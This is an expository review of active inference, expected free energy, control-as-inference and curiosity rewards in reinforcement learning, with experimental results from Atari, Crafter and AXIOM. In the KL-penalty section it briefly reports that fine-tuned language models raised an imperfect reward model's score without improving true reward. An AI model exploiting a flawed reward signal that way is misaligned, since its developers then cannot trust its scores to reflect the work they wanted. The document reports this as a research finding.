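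*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains that an agent can treat a conventional reward signal as an observation and prefer high values of it. This makes existing rewards easy to reuse, but designing a reward still takes as much work as before.

Expressing preferences as probabilities imposes a constraint that ordinary rewards lack. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its usual observation 60% of the time. If a designer wants the first observation with probability 0.8, no mixture of states can produce it that often. Solving for the implied state preferences gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. A planner can still use the preferences over observations alone, but they don't correspond to any valid preferences over states.

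In theory, it is safer to specify preferences over states and derive preferences over observations from them. But a large neural network learns its hidden states during training, and people may not be able to interpret those states well enough to say which they prefer. Champion and colleagues therefore expect preferences over observations to be more practical in many cases.

### Control as inference

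Reinforcement learning has its own way to treat action as inference, without information gain. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. It adds an imaginary event, "the agent acted optimally", with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward. The agent then asks which actions were probable given that this event occurred. If an action u has prior probability p(u) and a definite reward r(u), the answer is

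p(u | optimal) = p(u) × e^(r(u)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the inspection example, let r be ln p̃(o), and let the two actions be equally likely beforehand. With preferences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the agent inspects with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. Active inference multiplies the weight on inspecting by e^0.693, which is 2, and so raises this to 60%.

When outcomes depend on luck, conditioning on success can make the agent too optimistic. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of reward 0 and a 90% chance of reward −10, while a safe action always has reward −3. The gamble's expected reward is −9, so the safe action is much better. But the average of e^r is about 0.100 for the gamble and 0.050 for the safe action, so the agent chooses the gamble 67% of the time under this formula. The gamble is favored because, if things went well, the agent probably gambled and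 won.

Nuijten and colleagues describe a correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that stops the agent from treating chance events as if it controlled them. The corrected agent maximises expected reward and chooses the safe action, but it still has no direct reason to seek information. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also criticises Levine's framing and compares it with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible model of the world from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. This leads an uncertain agent to try different actions without an explicit reward for information.

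The optimal policy for fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty, π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z, has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reward as evidence that updates the reference model. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that training the model towards this optimum is variational inference, which explains where the penalty comes from.

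This reading fits actual training less well than the algebra suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers may limit drift by stopping training early, and says the formal result probably doesn't cover that case. It also cites a finding that, for the same distance from the reference model, explicit penalties raised the score from an imperfect reward model without improving true reward. Some training recipes, such as K2-Horizon's, omit the penalty.

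Replacing r(x)/β with −G would turn the formula into the active inference rule for choosing plans. The change adds little for a model that only writes an answer, because the model receives no new observation to gain information from. It matters when a model's tokens form a search query or run an experiment. The model must then also predict how each possible result would change its beliefs.

### Whether minimising free energy requires G

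The usual argument for G is that living things minimise variational free energy, so they should choose actions that minimise it in the future. Since they do not know their future observations, they have to minimise its expected value. Millidge and colleagues agree that this argument leads to some free energy of future observations, but deny that it leads to G.

They set two conditions for a natural extension of variational free energy. It should measure the divergence between a posterior belief and a generative model, and it should be an upper bound on expected surprise. Their candidate, the free energy of the future, meets both:

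FEF(u) = E_q(o,s|u)[ln q(s | o, u) − ln p̃(o, s)]

It differs from G only in its first term, which contains the belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

G(u) = FEF(u) − information gain

The part of G that makes an agent curious is therefore there "by construction", in the researchers' words, and does not come from extending free energy into the future. The subtraction also means that G is not an upper bound on expected surprise, the average of −ln p̃(o). If the agent's posterior is accurate, G is lower than expected surprise by exactly the information gain, so an agent can lower G without lowering expected surprise.

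Under the milder preferences in the example, the free energy of the future is 1.204 for inspecting and 0.916 for staying, so the agent stays. The paper concludes that this objective actively discourages exploration because it counts information gain as a complexity penalty, as ordinary variational free energy does. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for this example. An action that produces a or b by a coin flip unrelated to the hidden state also scores 1.204. Inspecting incurs a complexity penalty of 0.693, but its accuracy term is better than the coin flip's by the same amount. The agent is therefore indifferent to the information and has no reason to seek it.

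The result seems to conflict with Seth and colleagues' reply to the dark-room objection in the same year. They wrote that information-seeking terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism", and three of the four had also written *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* In the reply, they also acknowledged that expected free energy can take several forms, which experiments could compare. But if the form can be chosen, the free energy principle alone does not explain why an agent would leave the dark room.

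Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, over states and observations together. It keeps the information gain term. Unlike G, it reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived. However, it equals G minus the ambiguity, so it does not penalise noise. In the example, inspection scores 0.511 even if its result is a pure coin flip. Millidge and colleagues present the attraction to uncertain observations as an additional exploratory term, but it could lead an agent to spend its time watching noise from which it learns nothing.

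### Later derivations

Champion and colleagues accept that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities, and ask which definition of G is justified. Defining G as risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the example, yields the information gain form, but they find no rigorous argument for that definition. If the risk instead compares predicted and preferred states, G follows from the assumption that an agent will reach its preferred states. But this second G is only an upper bound on the first, so minimising it need not favour the same actions, and the information gain form does not follow from it.

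Friston and colleagues offer a derivation of G from physics, based on the probabilities of the paths a system can take. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* cites this work as the source of G's form. According to Champion and colleagues, the different versions of G agree in this derivation when random fluctuations are negligible, so that an agent can infer states almost perfectly from observations. Ambiguity is then close to zero, but Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation therefore leaves the case of noisy observations unresolved, although that is when an agent most needs a rule for deciding which observations are worth having.

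Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries changed the generative model instead of the objective. They multiplied the model by extra factors called epistemic priors, which favour actions that keep many states reachable, states that give predictable observations, and observations from which the agent would learn about its parameters. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises the average G plus a complexity penalty. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) turned an earlier version of this idea into a working algorithm, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends it to more kinds of parameters.

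This construction shows that the same machinery can handle perception and planning. It does not show that free energy minimisation requires curiosity, because the researchers chose the epistemic priors to produce G. The priors also depend on beliefs that the agent is still computing. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues rewrite the priors as explicit entropy terms added to the objective. They find that proper planning also needs the correction for optimism. They describe the choice of entropy terms as a modelling decision and as the only part of the method specific to active inference.

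Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, reach a more deflationary result. They start from the evidence lower bound and treat preferences as an intervention that replaces the distribution of observations with a desired one. Such an intervention cuts the link between observations and hidden states, because the observation no longer depends on the state. In the notation above, the biased model becomes p̃(o) × q(s | u) instead of p̃(o) × q(s | o, u). The two belief terms in G then cancel, leaving

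G(u) = −E_q(o|u)[ln p̃(o)]

which is preference fit alone. The full training objective has a term for learning to predict the next observation, a term for reaching preferred observations, and a term for keeping the choice of actions varied. Akgül and colleagues identify the last two as maximum-entropy policy search, an established method in reinforcement learning, and say that the desired distribution plays the role of the reward function. In the inspection example, this objective gives the same 43% chance of inspecting as control as inference.

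The disagreement is over whether a preferred observation should still count as evidence about its cause. G contains information gain if it should, but if an intervention has replaced the observation, the information gain disappears and the agent explores only because its actions vary at random. Akgül and colleagues also judge that attempts to apply active inference to control have largely rederived familiar exploration rewards, including information gain. Reinforcement learning researchers add those rewards deliberately and can justify them by how well the resulting agents learn.

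## Curiosity rewards and how agents trained on them behave

Curiosity rewards are usually bonuses. An agent learns from r = e + i, where e is the reward for its task and i is an intrinsic reward that keeps it exploring until it finds e. In some experiments, researchers dropped e and trained agents on i alone, which made curiosity the primary objective. How such an agent behaves depends on which curiosity reward it receives, and especially on how large that reward is when there is nothing left to learn.

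### Visit counts, prediction error and random networks

The oldest approach gives an agent a smaller reward each time it returns to a state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two common formulas for this reward, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The reward for the hundredth visit is 0.01 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second. Counting works on a small grid but not on camera images or game screens, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so almost every state has a count of one.

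Pseudo-counts get around this with a model that assigns each image a probability. Suppose the probability is ρ before the model trains on the image and ρ′ afterwards. For an ordinary tally of N visits in n observations, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training raises the image's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, N is 0.98. The agent then treats the image as one it has seen about once, even if it has seen only similar images.

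Another approach is to reward the agent for situations that it predicts badly. A forward model predicts what will follow an action, and its error is the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this as the surprise −ln p of the next observation, and in practice use the squared error

i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current image, a is the action, x′ is the next image, f is the forward model, and φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The forward model learns to lower this error, much as a language model learns to lower its next-token loss, while the agent learns to choose actions that raise the forward model's error.

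The curiosity reward depends heavily on which features the model predicts. If it predicts raw pixels, small irrelevant details can dominate the error. Random features come from a network whose random weights never change, which keeps the reward stable but may discard something important. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive images. They tend to retain what the agent can control and drop things like drifting clouds, but they can miss important events that the agent cannot immediately affect.

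Random network distillation does without a forward model. A target network with fixed random weights converts each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce that list:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small for images like those the predictor has trained on, so the reward falls with repeated visits, like a bonus based on visit counts. A good enough predictor could copy the target on every possible image, which would eliminate the reward. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose, which suggests that ordinary training does not teach the predictor to copy the target on unfamiliar images. However, the reward can be high for new images whether or not they are useful. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge,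 it spiked both when the agent picked up a torch and when it lost a life.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep receiving reward for watching random noise, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television in the agent's world shows the result of a fair coin flip at every step. Once the agent has learned that heads has a probability of 0.5, its loss on each flip is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. It therefore receives a reward of 0.693 nats per step indefinitely, but none in a room it has learned to predict perfectly. If the screen had 1,000 pixels, each set by an independent fair coin flip, the reward would be 693 nats per step.

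A reward for information gain behaves differently. The agent can learn only the coin's bias (its probability of heads) from the screen. The expected information gain from the next flip is the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the average entropy the flip would have if the agent knew the bias. If the agent initially considers every bias equally likely, the expected gain from the first flip is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats.

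| Flips seen, half of them heads | Prediction error on the next flip | Expected information gain about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

After a large number of flips, n, the gain is about 1/(2n). Almost any other part of the world that the agent has not yet learned will soon offer a larger gain.

Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in their games, so they created it by putting a television in a three-dimensional maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents received rewards for prediction error and for reaching a goal in the farthest room. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. Even without real randomness, some prediction error never goes away if the forward model is too weak or part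 of the world is out of view, and the agent keeps receiving a reward for it.

Random network distillation handles the coin well because the screen shows only two images and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both. Static is harder because every frame is new, so the reward falls only if the predictor generalises from the frames it has seen to new ones.

### Learning progress and disagreement

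In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later developed the idea for robots. This reward, learning progress, is

i = (loss of the old model) − (loss of the updated model)

on the same observation. If training lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the agent earns 0.5. A fully learned coin earns nothing, because the loss stays at 0.693, and so does anything that the agent already predicts perfectly. The agent should therefore spend its time on things that it can learn but has not learned yet.

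Learning progress is difficult to measure in a large network. A single update changes the loss only slightly, and comparing the model before and after updates takes extra computation, so Burda and colleagues judged such methods hard to scale. A model can also forget what it has learned and earn the same reward again by relearning it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revives the approach, citing evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore, but still describes robust exploration around noisy screens as an open problem.

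Information gain about a model's parameters has the firmest theoretical basis, but an exact belief about a neural network's parameters is intractable. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, approximate it with an ensemble, a set of models that start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. They begin from

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

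where h is the features of the next image, w is the parameters, s is the model's current state and a is the action. This is the same subtraction as for the coin. If every model assumes noise of the same fixed size, the last term is constant. Information gain is then highest where the models' predictions are furthest apart, so the researchers use the variance of those predictions as the reward:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

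Here K is the number of models, μₖ is the prediction of model k and μ̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose heads is 1, tails is 0, and five untrained models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their disagreement is 0.1. If each model then trains on its own 100 flips, the expected disagreement falls to 0.0025, while the squared error on each new flip remains about 0.25. With more data, the disagreement approaches zero.

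However, models with the same design can agree because they make the same mistake, and the agent then has no reason to explore where they are wrong. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a neural network's uncertainty is a long-standing unsolved problem. Their method also fixes the noise size, so the agent is rewarded for learning an outcome's average but not its variability.

### NDIGO and the choice of horizon

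Gheshlaghi Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, proposed a remedy for the noisy television that needs no ensemble. Their method, Neural Differential Information Gain Optimisation (NDIGO), rewards an observation for how much it improves a prediction of a later one:

i = L(o at time t + H, predicted without oₜ) − L(o at time t + H, predicted with oₜ)

Here L is the loss, −ln p, and H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead. One coin flip does not help predict another, so both losses are 0.693 and the reward is zero. If both predictions are accurate, the average reward equals the extra information that oₜ provides about the later observation. This is information about the current state of the world, as in expected free energy, not about the model's parameters.

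The researchers tested NDIGO in a small grid world with five rooms, where the agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. One room held an object that stayed still within an episode but changed place between episodes. Another held an object that jumped to a random position at every step. The agents received only intrinsic rewards, and each episode lasted 400 steps.

| Reward | Steps with the still object in view | Steps with the noisy object in view |
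|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 158.3 |
| Learning progress | 27.3 | 22.5 |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 144.8 | 23.8 |
| NDIGO, four steps ahead | 300.4 | 1.4 |

The agent with the plain prediction-error reward went to the noise and almost never saw the still object. The agent rewarded for learning progress avoided the noise but did little better than random actions, which fits the complaint that learning progress is hard to measure.

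Partly predictable noise can distract NDIGO. When the researchers replaced the jumping object with one that wandered one cell at a time, NDIGO with a one-step horizon watched it for 356 of the 400 steps and never saw the still object. Seeing the wandering object's current position helps predict its next one, but that information is soon useless. With a four-step horizon, the agent ignored the wandering object and watched the still one for 290 steps. In a longer maze, though, short horizons did better. NDIGO reached the last room in 68% of episodes with a one-step horizon and 82% with two steps, but never with five or ten. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon to suit the environment, just as the designer of an active inference agent has to weigh information against preferences.

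### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to influence what happens next. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, meaning how much the action reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. In an open field where four moves lead to four different places, empowerment is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. In a corner where two of the moves leave the agent where it is, only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to ln 3, or 1.099. A television that flips its coin whatever the agent does adds nothing.

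This makes empowerment resistant to noise, but an agent that maximises it need not explore. An agent that knows its world perfectly still prefers the open field to the corner, and may stay in the field. Calculating empowerment also requires a model of every action's effects, including those of actions the agent has never tried. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated empowerment from records of play and assumed that an untried action could lead to any state with equal probability. By that estimate, a state where the agent has tried nothing has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximised it would have no reason to go there and learn what its actions do.

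### Curiosity alone in video games

In the largest test of curiosity as the only reward, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which one agent controlled both paddles, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. They used game scores only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive can score well.

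Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent pressing random buttons in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel games explored much more of the game than one trained on 128, reaching 11 levels, finding secret rooms and defeating bosses. In Pong, rallies grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking.

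All of these agents started from random parameters, so curiosity provided a learning signal from the beginning. Verifiable rewards cannot do this for an untrained language model. But in about a quarter of the Atari games, the agents failed to beat even random button presses.

Scores rose mainly because of how people design games. In Breakout, a player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, and each broken brick leaves a pattern that is less familiar and harder to predict. Losing sends the agent back to the opening screen, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it learns to stay alive. More generally, games tend to show new scenery to players who make progress.

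Curiosity-trained agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures either to scores that have little to do with exploration or to agents that explored inefficiently.

Montezuma's Revenge has long been difficult for reinforcement learning because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it using random network distillation and no game score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They also collected points, since they needed keys to open doors to new rooms, and four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. Their scores later fell because the agents stopped using objects once they had used them so often that doing so again brought almost no reward. When the researchers added the game score to the reward, their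 best agent often found 22 rooms, and the score rewarded it for keeping useful behaviours.

This decay affects any curiosity reward that works as intended, because the reward for a skill disappears as the agent masters it. The agent then needs some other reason to keep using the skill. In the large-scale study's maze, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received curiosity rewards usually learned to reach it every time. The task reward, not the curiosity bonus, determined their final behavior.

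Agents trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. learned faster on a second level that looked similar, whichever kind of features they used. On a third level with a night-time colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training.

### Exploring before the task is known

An agent can also train on curiosity alone before it learns any tasks. Sekar and colleagues' method, Plan2Explore, does this with a reward based on ensemble disagreement. The agent learns a world model from images and trains its exploration policy on sequences that the model predicts, so it can seek places where it expects the ensemble's predictions to disagree. An agent with a prediction-error reward discovers that a place is novel only after visiting it, and may then learn to return after the place is no longer novel.

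Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks with simulated bodies. After the agent had explored without task rewards, they gave it a reward function and trained a new policy inside the world model, without further contact with the environment. These agents generally did better than agents trained on other curiosity rewards. They came close to Dreamer, an agent that had received task rewards throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop.

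In a more informative comparison, the researchers trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used the data it collected to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did no better than policies trained on data from random exploration, whereas those trained on Plan2Explore's data did well on all the tasks. An agent that pursues one task collects little data about anything else, so curiosity is most useful when nobody knows the task in advance.

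A broader comparison gave weaker results. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which covers 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Agents first trained for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic rewards, then for 100,000 steps on a task reward. The eight methods tested used the same underlying learning algorithm, so that only the intrinsic rewards differed. These included prediction error, disagreement, random network distillation, and rewards for visiting varied states or learning distinguishable skills. None of the methods solved the benchmark when compared with agents that had trained on each task's own reward for 2 million steps.

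A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results from images with a method that learns a world model. It also noted that the environment is almost identical in the two stages, which makes the benchmark easier for agents that have already learned how that environment works. Pretraining still helped when the researchers changed the environment's appearance and dynamics, but they thought real-world use would need further precautions. Because the agents were controlling a familiar body, their near-optimal scores are weaker evidence for curiosity as a general pretraining objective than they appear.

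Later work has often used curiosity to improve a model instead of an agent's score. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for example, rewards a robot for collecting experience that improves its vision model, and evaluates the method mainly by how well that model reconstructs unseen images.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. Lidayan and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older play it for up to 20 minutes, without a stated goal or a visible score. They also trained agents for 1 million steps on one of three rewards. NovelD rewards reaching the edge of familiar territory, and APT rewards visiting varied states. The third reward is for staying healthy and earning the game's own achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

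Adults explored better than the curious agents on every measure. The agents with the achievement reward also beat the curious ones on most measures and matched the adults in average achievements per game. Agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance, but more than half of the adults and about three-quarters of the children had already played Minecraft, while the agents had to learn things like the use of trees from scratch.

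The researchers then measured every player's entropy, information gain and empowerment. They calculated entropy from the share of time a player spent in each state, so it is high for players who divide their time among many states. They used a count-based substitute for information gain, in which trying an action N times in a state yields a total of ln(1 + N). The first try adds 0.693, the second 0.405 and the tenth 0.095, whether or not the action has any effect. They calculated empowerment by summing the values of the formula above over all states.

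In the study's best-known result, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off for both people and agents, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that explorers should look for new states early and for control later.

The results for information gain have changed from one version to the next. In an early workshop paper, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, it correlated with exploration success in people but not in agents. In the 2025 preprint, only entropy and empowerment correlated consistently with people's progress. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that all three measures correlated with progress in adults and children, though information gain did so less strongly in children. This evidence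 cannot settle whether information gain is a good reward, because it comes from about 50 people and the measure credits actions that have no effect.

Even the steadier correlations follow partly from how the measures are defined. In the preprint, a state includes the player's inventory, so a player who makes a new tool automatically enters new states. Total empowerment also grows as the player tries actions in more states. Good players would therefore tend to score higher on both measures even if they were pursuing something else. For example, the agents with the achievement reward reached about the same entropy and empowerment as those with the NovelD reward. The agents trained to maximise entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents, probably in part because their reward measured variety in a learned description of the game rather than in the researchers' list of states.

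Goals may explain some of what the three measures miss, since none of the curiosity rewards includes a way to choose a goal and persist with it. Among the 10 children who talked enough for analysis, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements. The correlation was 0.8, but this is a small exploratory result.

Language models can set goals without any curiosity reward. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports in *Дослідники виявили, що коли в ШІ агентів немає нагальної роботи* that researchers at MIT left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The agents invented challenges, such as reaching the island's highest point, and six discovered they could throw a block farther by releasing it in mid-jump. When the researchers later assigned tasks on the island, these agents usually outperformed identical ones that had never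 been there. Their exploration drew on what the model had already learned from human text, whereas the curious agents in Atari and Crafter learned only from their rewards.

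## How far active inference systems have been scaled

The largest active inference agents described so far play simple arcade games or control simulated robots. AXIOM, the best known of them, has at most 1.6 million parameters, while the largest K2-Horizon language model has 375 billion.

### What limits their size

Conventional reinforcement learning avoids scoring every sequence of actions by storing a value for each state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, however it got there. Expected free energy, G, depends on the agent's history, because a place offers information only to an agent that has not already learned what is there. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, explain that most planners based on G have therefore had to search through possible futures. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations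 at each step, the number of branches grows 40-fold per step, reaching about 102 million after five steps.

Only certain kinds of model can update beliefs exactly with little computation. An agent with a table of how often each observation followed each state can update its belief by adding one to a count. A neural network has no equivalent, because a single observation is evidence about all its weights at once. But tables grow with the number of combinations they cover. Twenty yes-or-no properties give about a million possible states, and a table of transitions between them has about a trillion entries for each action. Designers usually treat the properties as independent, which reduces this to 20 tables of four numbers, but the model then misses any interaction between the properties.

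Someone also has to decide what the hidden states are. In a maze, they might be the agent's position and the location of a reward. In open text, they would include the topic, the writer's purpose and the facts the text describes, and no designer could list them all. A neural network can learn its own states instead, though people may not be able to interpret them.

### From tables to neural networks

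The earliest agents had small tables and a short list of plans, and they computed G for each plan. A later method, sophisticated inference, searches a tree of future actions and beliefs, so it can represent conditional plans. However, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead.

Deep active inference replaces the tables with neural networks, which allows larger models, but most versions leave out part of the theory, according to the review by Nuijten and de Vries. Some agents train a network to choose actions and never plan with G. Others train a second network to predict G, much as many reinforcement learning agents predict reward. One uses an image of the goal as its preference and leaves out information gain. Another keeps a tree search, guided by a network that has learned the agent's habits, but can choose only among discrete actions.

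Nuijten and de Vries kept the information terms and avoided the tree search. Their agent learns a world model whose neural networks convert states and actions into features, φ. The last layer of each network is a Bayesian linear regression, so the agent can update its belief about those weights exactly. The information it expects to gain about how the world changes is

gain = (d/2) × ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

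where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state and S is a matrix that summarises the data so far. The term φᵀSφ is small for familiar features and large for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the state has one dimension, and a feature of size 1 has a prior precision of 1. The gain is 0.347 nats before the agent has seen the feature, 0.048 after 9 examples and 0.005 after 99.

Because this formula is smooth, the agent can improve a whole sequence of actions by gradient descent instead of comparing sequences one by one. The amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, but gradient descent may produce a plan that is better only than similar plans.

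The researchers tested the agent on four control problems with sparse rewards, including the mountain-car problem that Friston and colleagues had used in 2009. In its tenth episode, the agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps, held the tip of a two-link arm above the goal height for 21%, and balanced a pole on a cart for 89%. On these three problems, it did better than four reinforcement learning baselines, including one with an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem.

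Without the information terms, the agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did reach it. This is good evidence that information gain matters when rewards are sparse. The designer still had to choose the scale of the preferences, but it did not have to be precise. One scale worked for all four problems, and on the three where the researchers varied it, the agent also succeeded with a scale ten times smaller.

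However, these are small problems, and the researchers gave the agent the reward function. The agent also tracks uncertainty only in the last layer of each network. If the earlier layers produce the same features for two different situations, the agent treats those situations as equally familiar.

### Distributional Active Inference

Akgül and colleagues tested their method on a wider range of tasks. They write that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. Their method needs no explicit world model. It combines active inference with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole range of total rewards an action might bring, not only the average. They added an encoder that maps each situation and action to a probability distribution over hidden variables, so that the agent can apply what it learns in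 one situation to others with similar futures.

The active inference agent was compared with other methods on 19 simulated control tasks, with 5 or 10 runs per task. The methods were ranked within each run, with 1 as the best rank. The other methods included DTD3, which is the same agent without the active inference component, and DSAC, an established distributional method.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Methods ranked | Distributional Active Inference | DTD3 | DSAC |
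|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (EvoGym) | 7 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Simulated bodies (DeepMind Control Suite) | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Simulated bodies, from camera images | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

These are average ranks for final performance. The results for learning speed were similar, and the method took about 12% longer to run than DTD3. Ranks do not show how large an advantage is, however. Akgül and colleagues say that the method performed about as well as existing ones on tasks where it did not outperform them.

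A smaller experiment suggests that the advantage depends on the world having a simpler underlying structure. In a grid world where the agent saw a two-dimensional position but only one hidden dimension mattered, the method kept working over long distances while the alternatives failed. When the world had no such structure, all the methods performed similarly.

The objective leaves out information gain, as in the derivation by Akgül and colleagues, although they say that the agent's uncertainty about future rewards encourages exploration. The results therefore support learning compact hidden variables, which other branches of machine learning also do, but provide little evidence for or against expected free energy as an objective.

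### Renormalising models

Another approach keeps discrete states but arranges them in a hierarchy. Friston, Heins and colleagues introduced this approach, called renormalising generative models, in *From pixels to planning* (2024). The name comes from renormalisation in physics, which describes a system at successively coarser scales. Each model represents small patches of an image with discrete states, then summarises each group of neighbouring patches with a single state at the next level. Higher levels also cover longer stretches of time.

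If each group is two patches wide and two high, a grid of 1,024 patches shrinks to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. Each table links a state only to the few states below it, which avoids one enormous table for the whole image. Friston and colleagues applied the models to image classification, short video clips, music and simple arcade games.

This works when nearby things belong together, as they usually do in images. It suits text less well, because a pronoun or a step in a proof may depend on something several pages earlier. A fixed hierarchy would connect such distant passages only near the top, where each state must summarise a lot of text.

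### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) took from this work the idea that a model can build its own structure as data arrive. The system came from VERSES AI, a company in Vancouver where Friston was chief scientist, and it learns to play games from pixels without neural networks or gradient descent. It has four mixture models, which explain data by sorting them into groups:

- The slot mixture model assigns each pixel to an object by its colour and position. A cluster of orange pixels might become a ball with a location, colour and size.
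- The identity mixture model groups objects by colour and shape, so that whatever the agent learns about one ball applies to others like it.
- The transition mixture model holds a shared library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing.
- The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion and reward will come next, using such things as the object's position, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

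AXIOM adds a new group to a model when the existing groups fit an observation badly, meaning that the best one scores below ln p₀ + ln α. Here p₀ is the probability density that an empty group assigns to the observation, and α sets how readily the model grows. With p₀ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the threshold is ln 0.001.

Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging groups in the recurrent model, and it keeps a merger if it lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about rewards and motions. This lets it learn a general rule from separate events, such as a ball hitting the bottom of the screen in different places and the player losing a point each time. In some games, scores fell sharply without merging, from an average of 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

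To choose an action, AXIOM simulates the results of different action sequences and scores them by expected reward plus information gain. It tries only some of the possible sequences, and the researchers timed it with 64 to 512 per decision.

The researchers also built the benchmark, Gameworld 10k. It has ten games, which they generated with help from a language model, and an agent gets 10,000 steps to learn each one. The objects are single-coloured shapes that follow continuous paths and occasionally interact. The researchers compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model and trains on experience simulated by it, and with BBF, which learns without a world model and is known for needing little data. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

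| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
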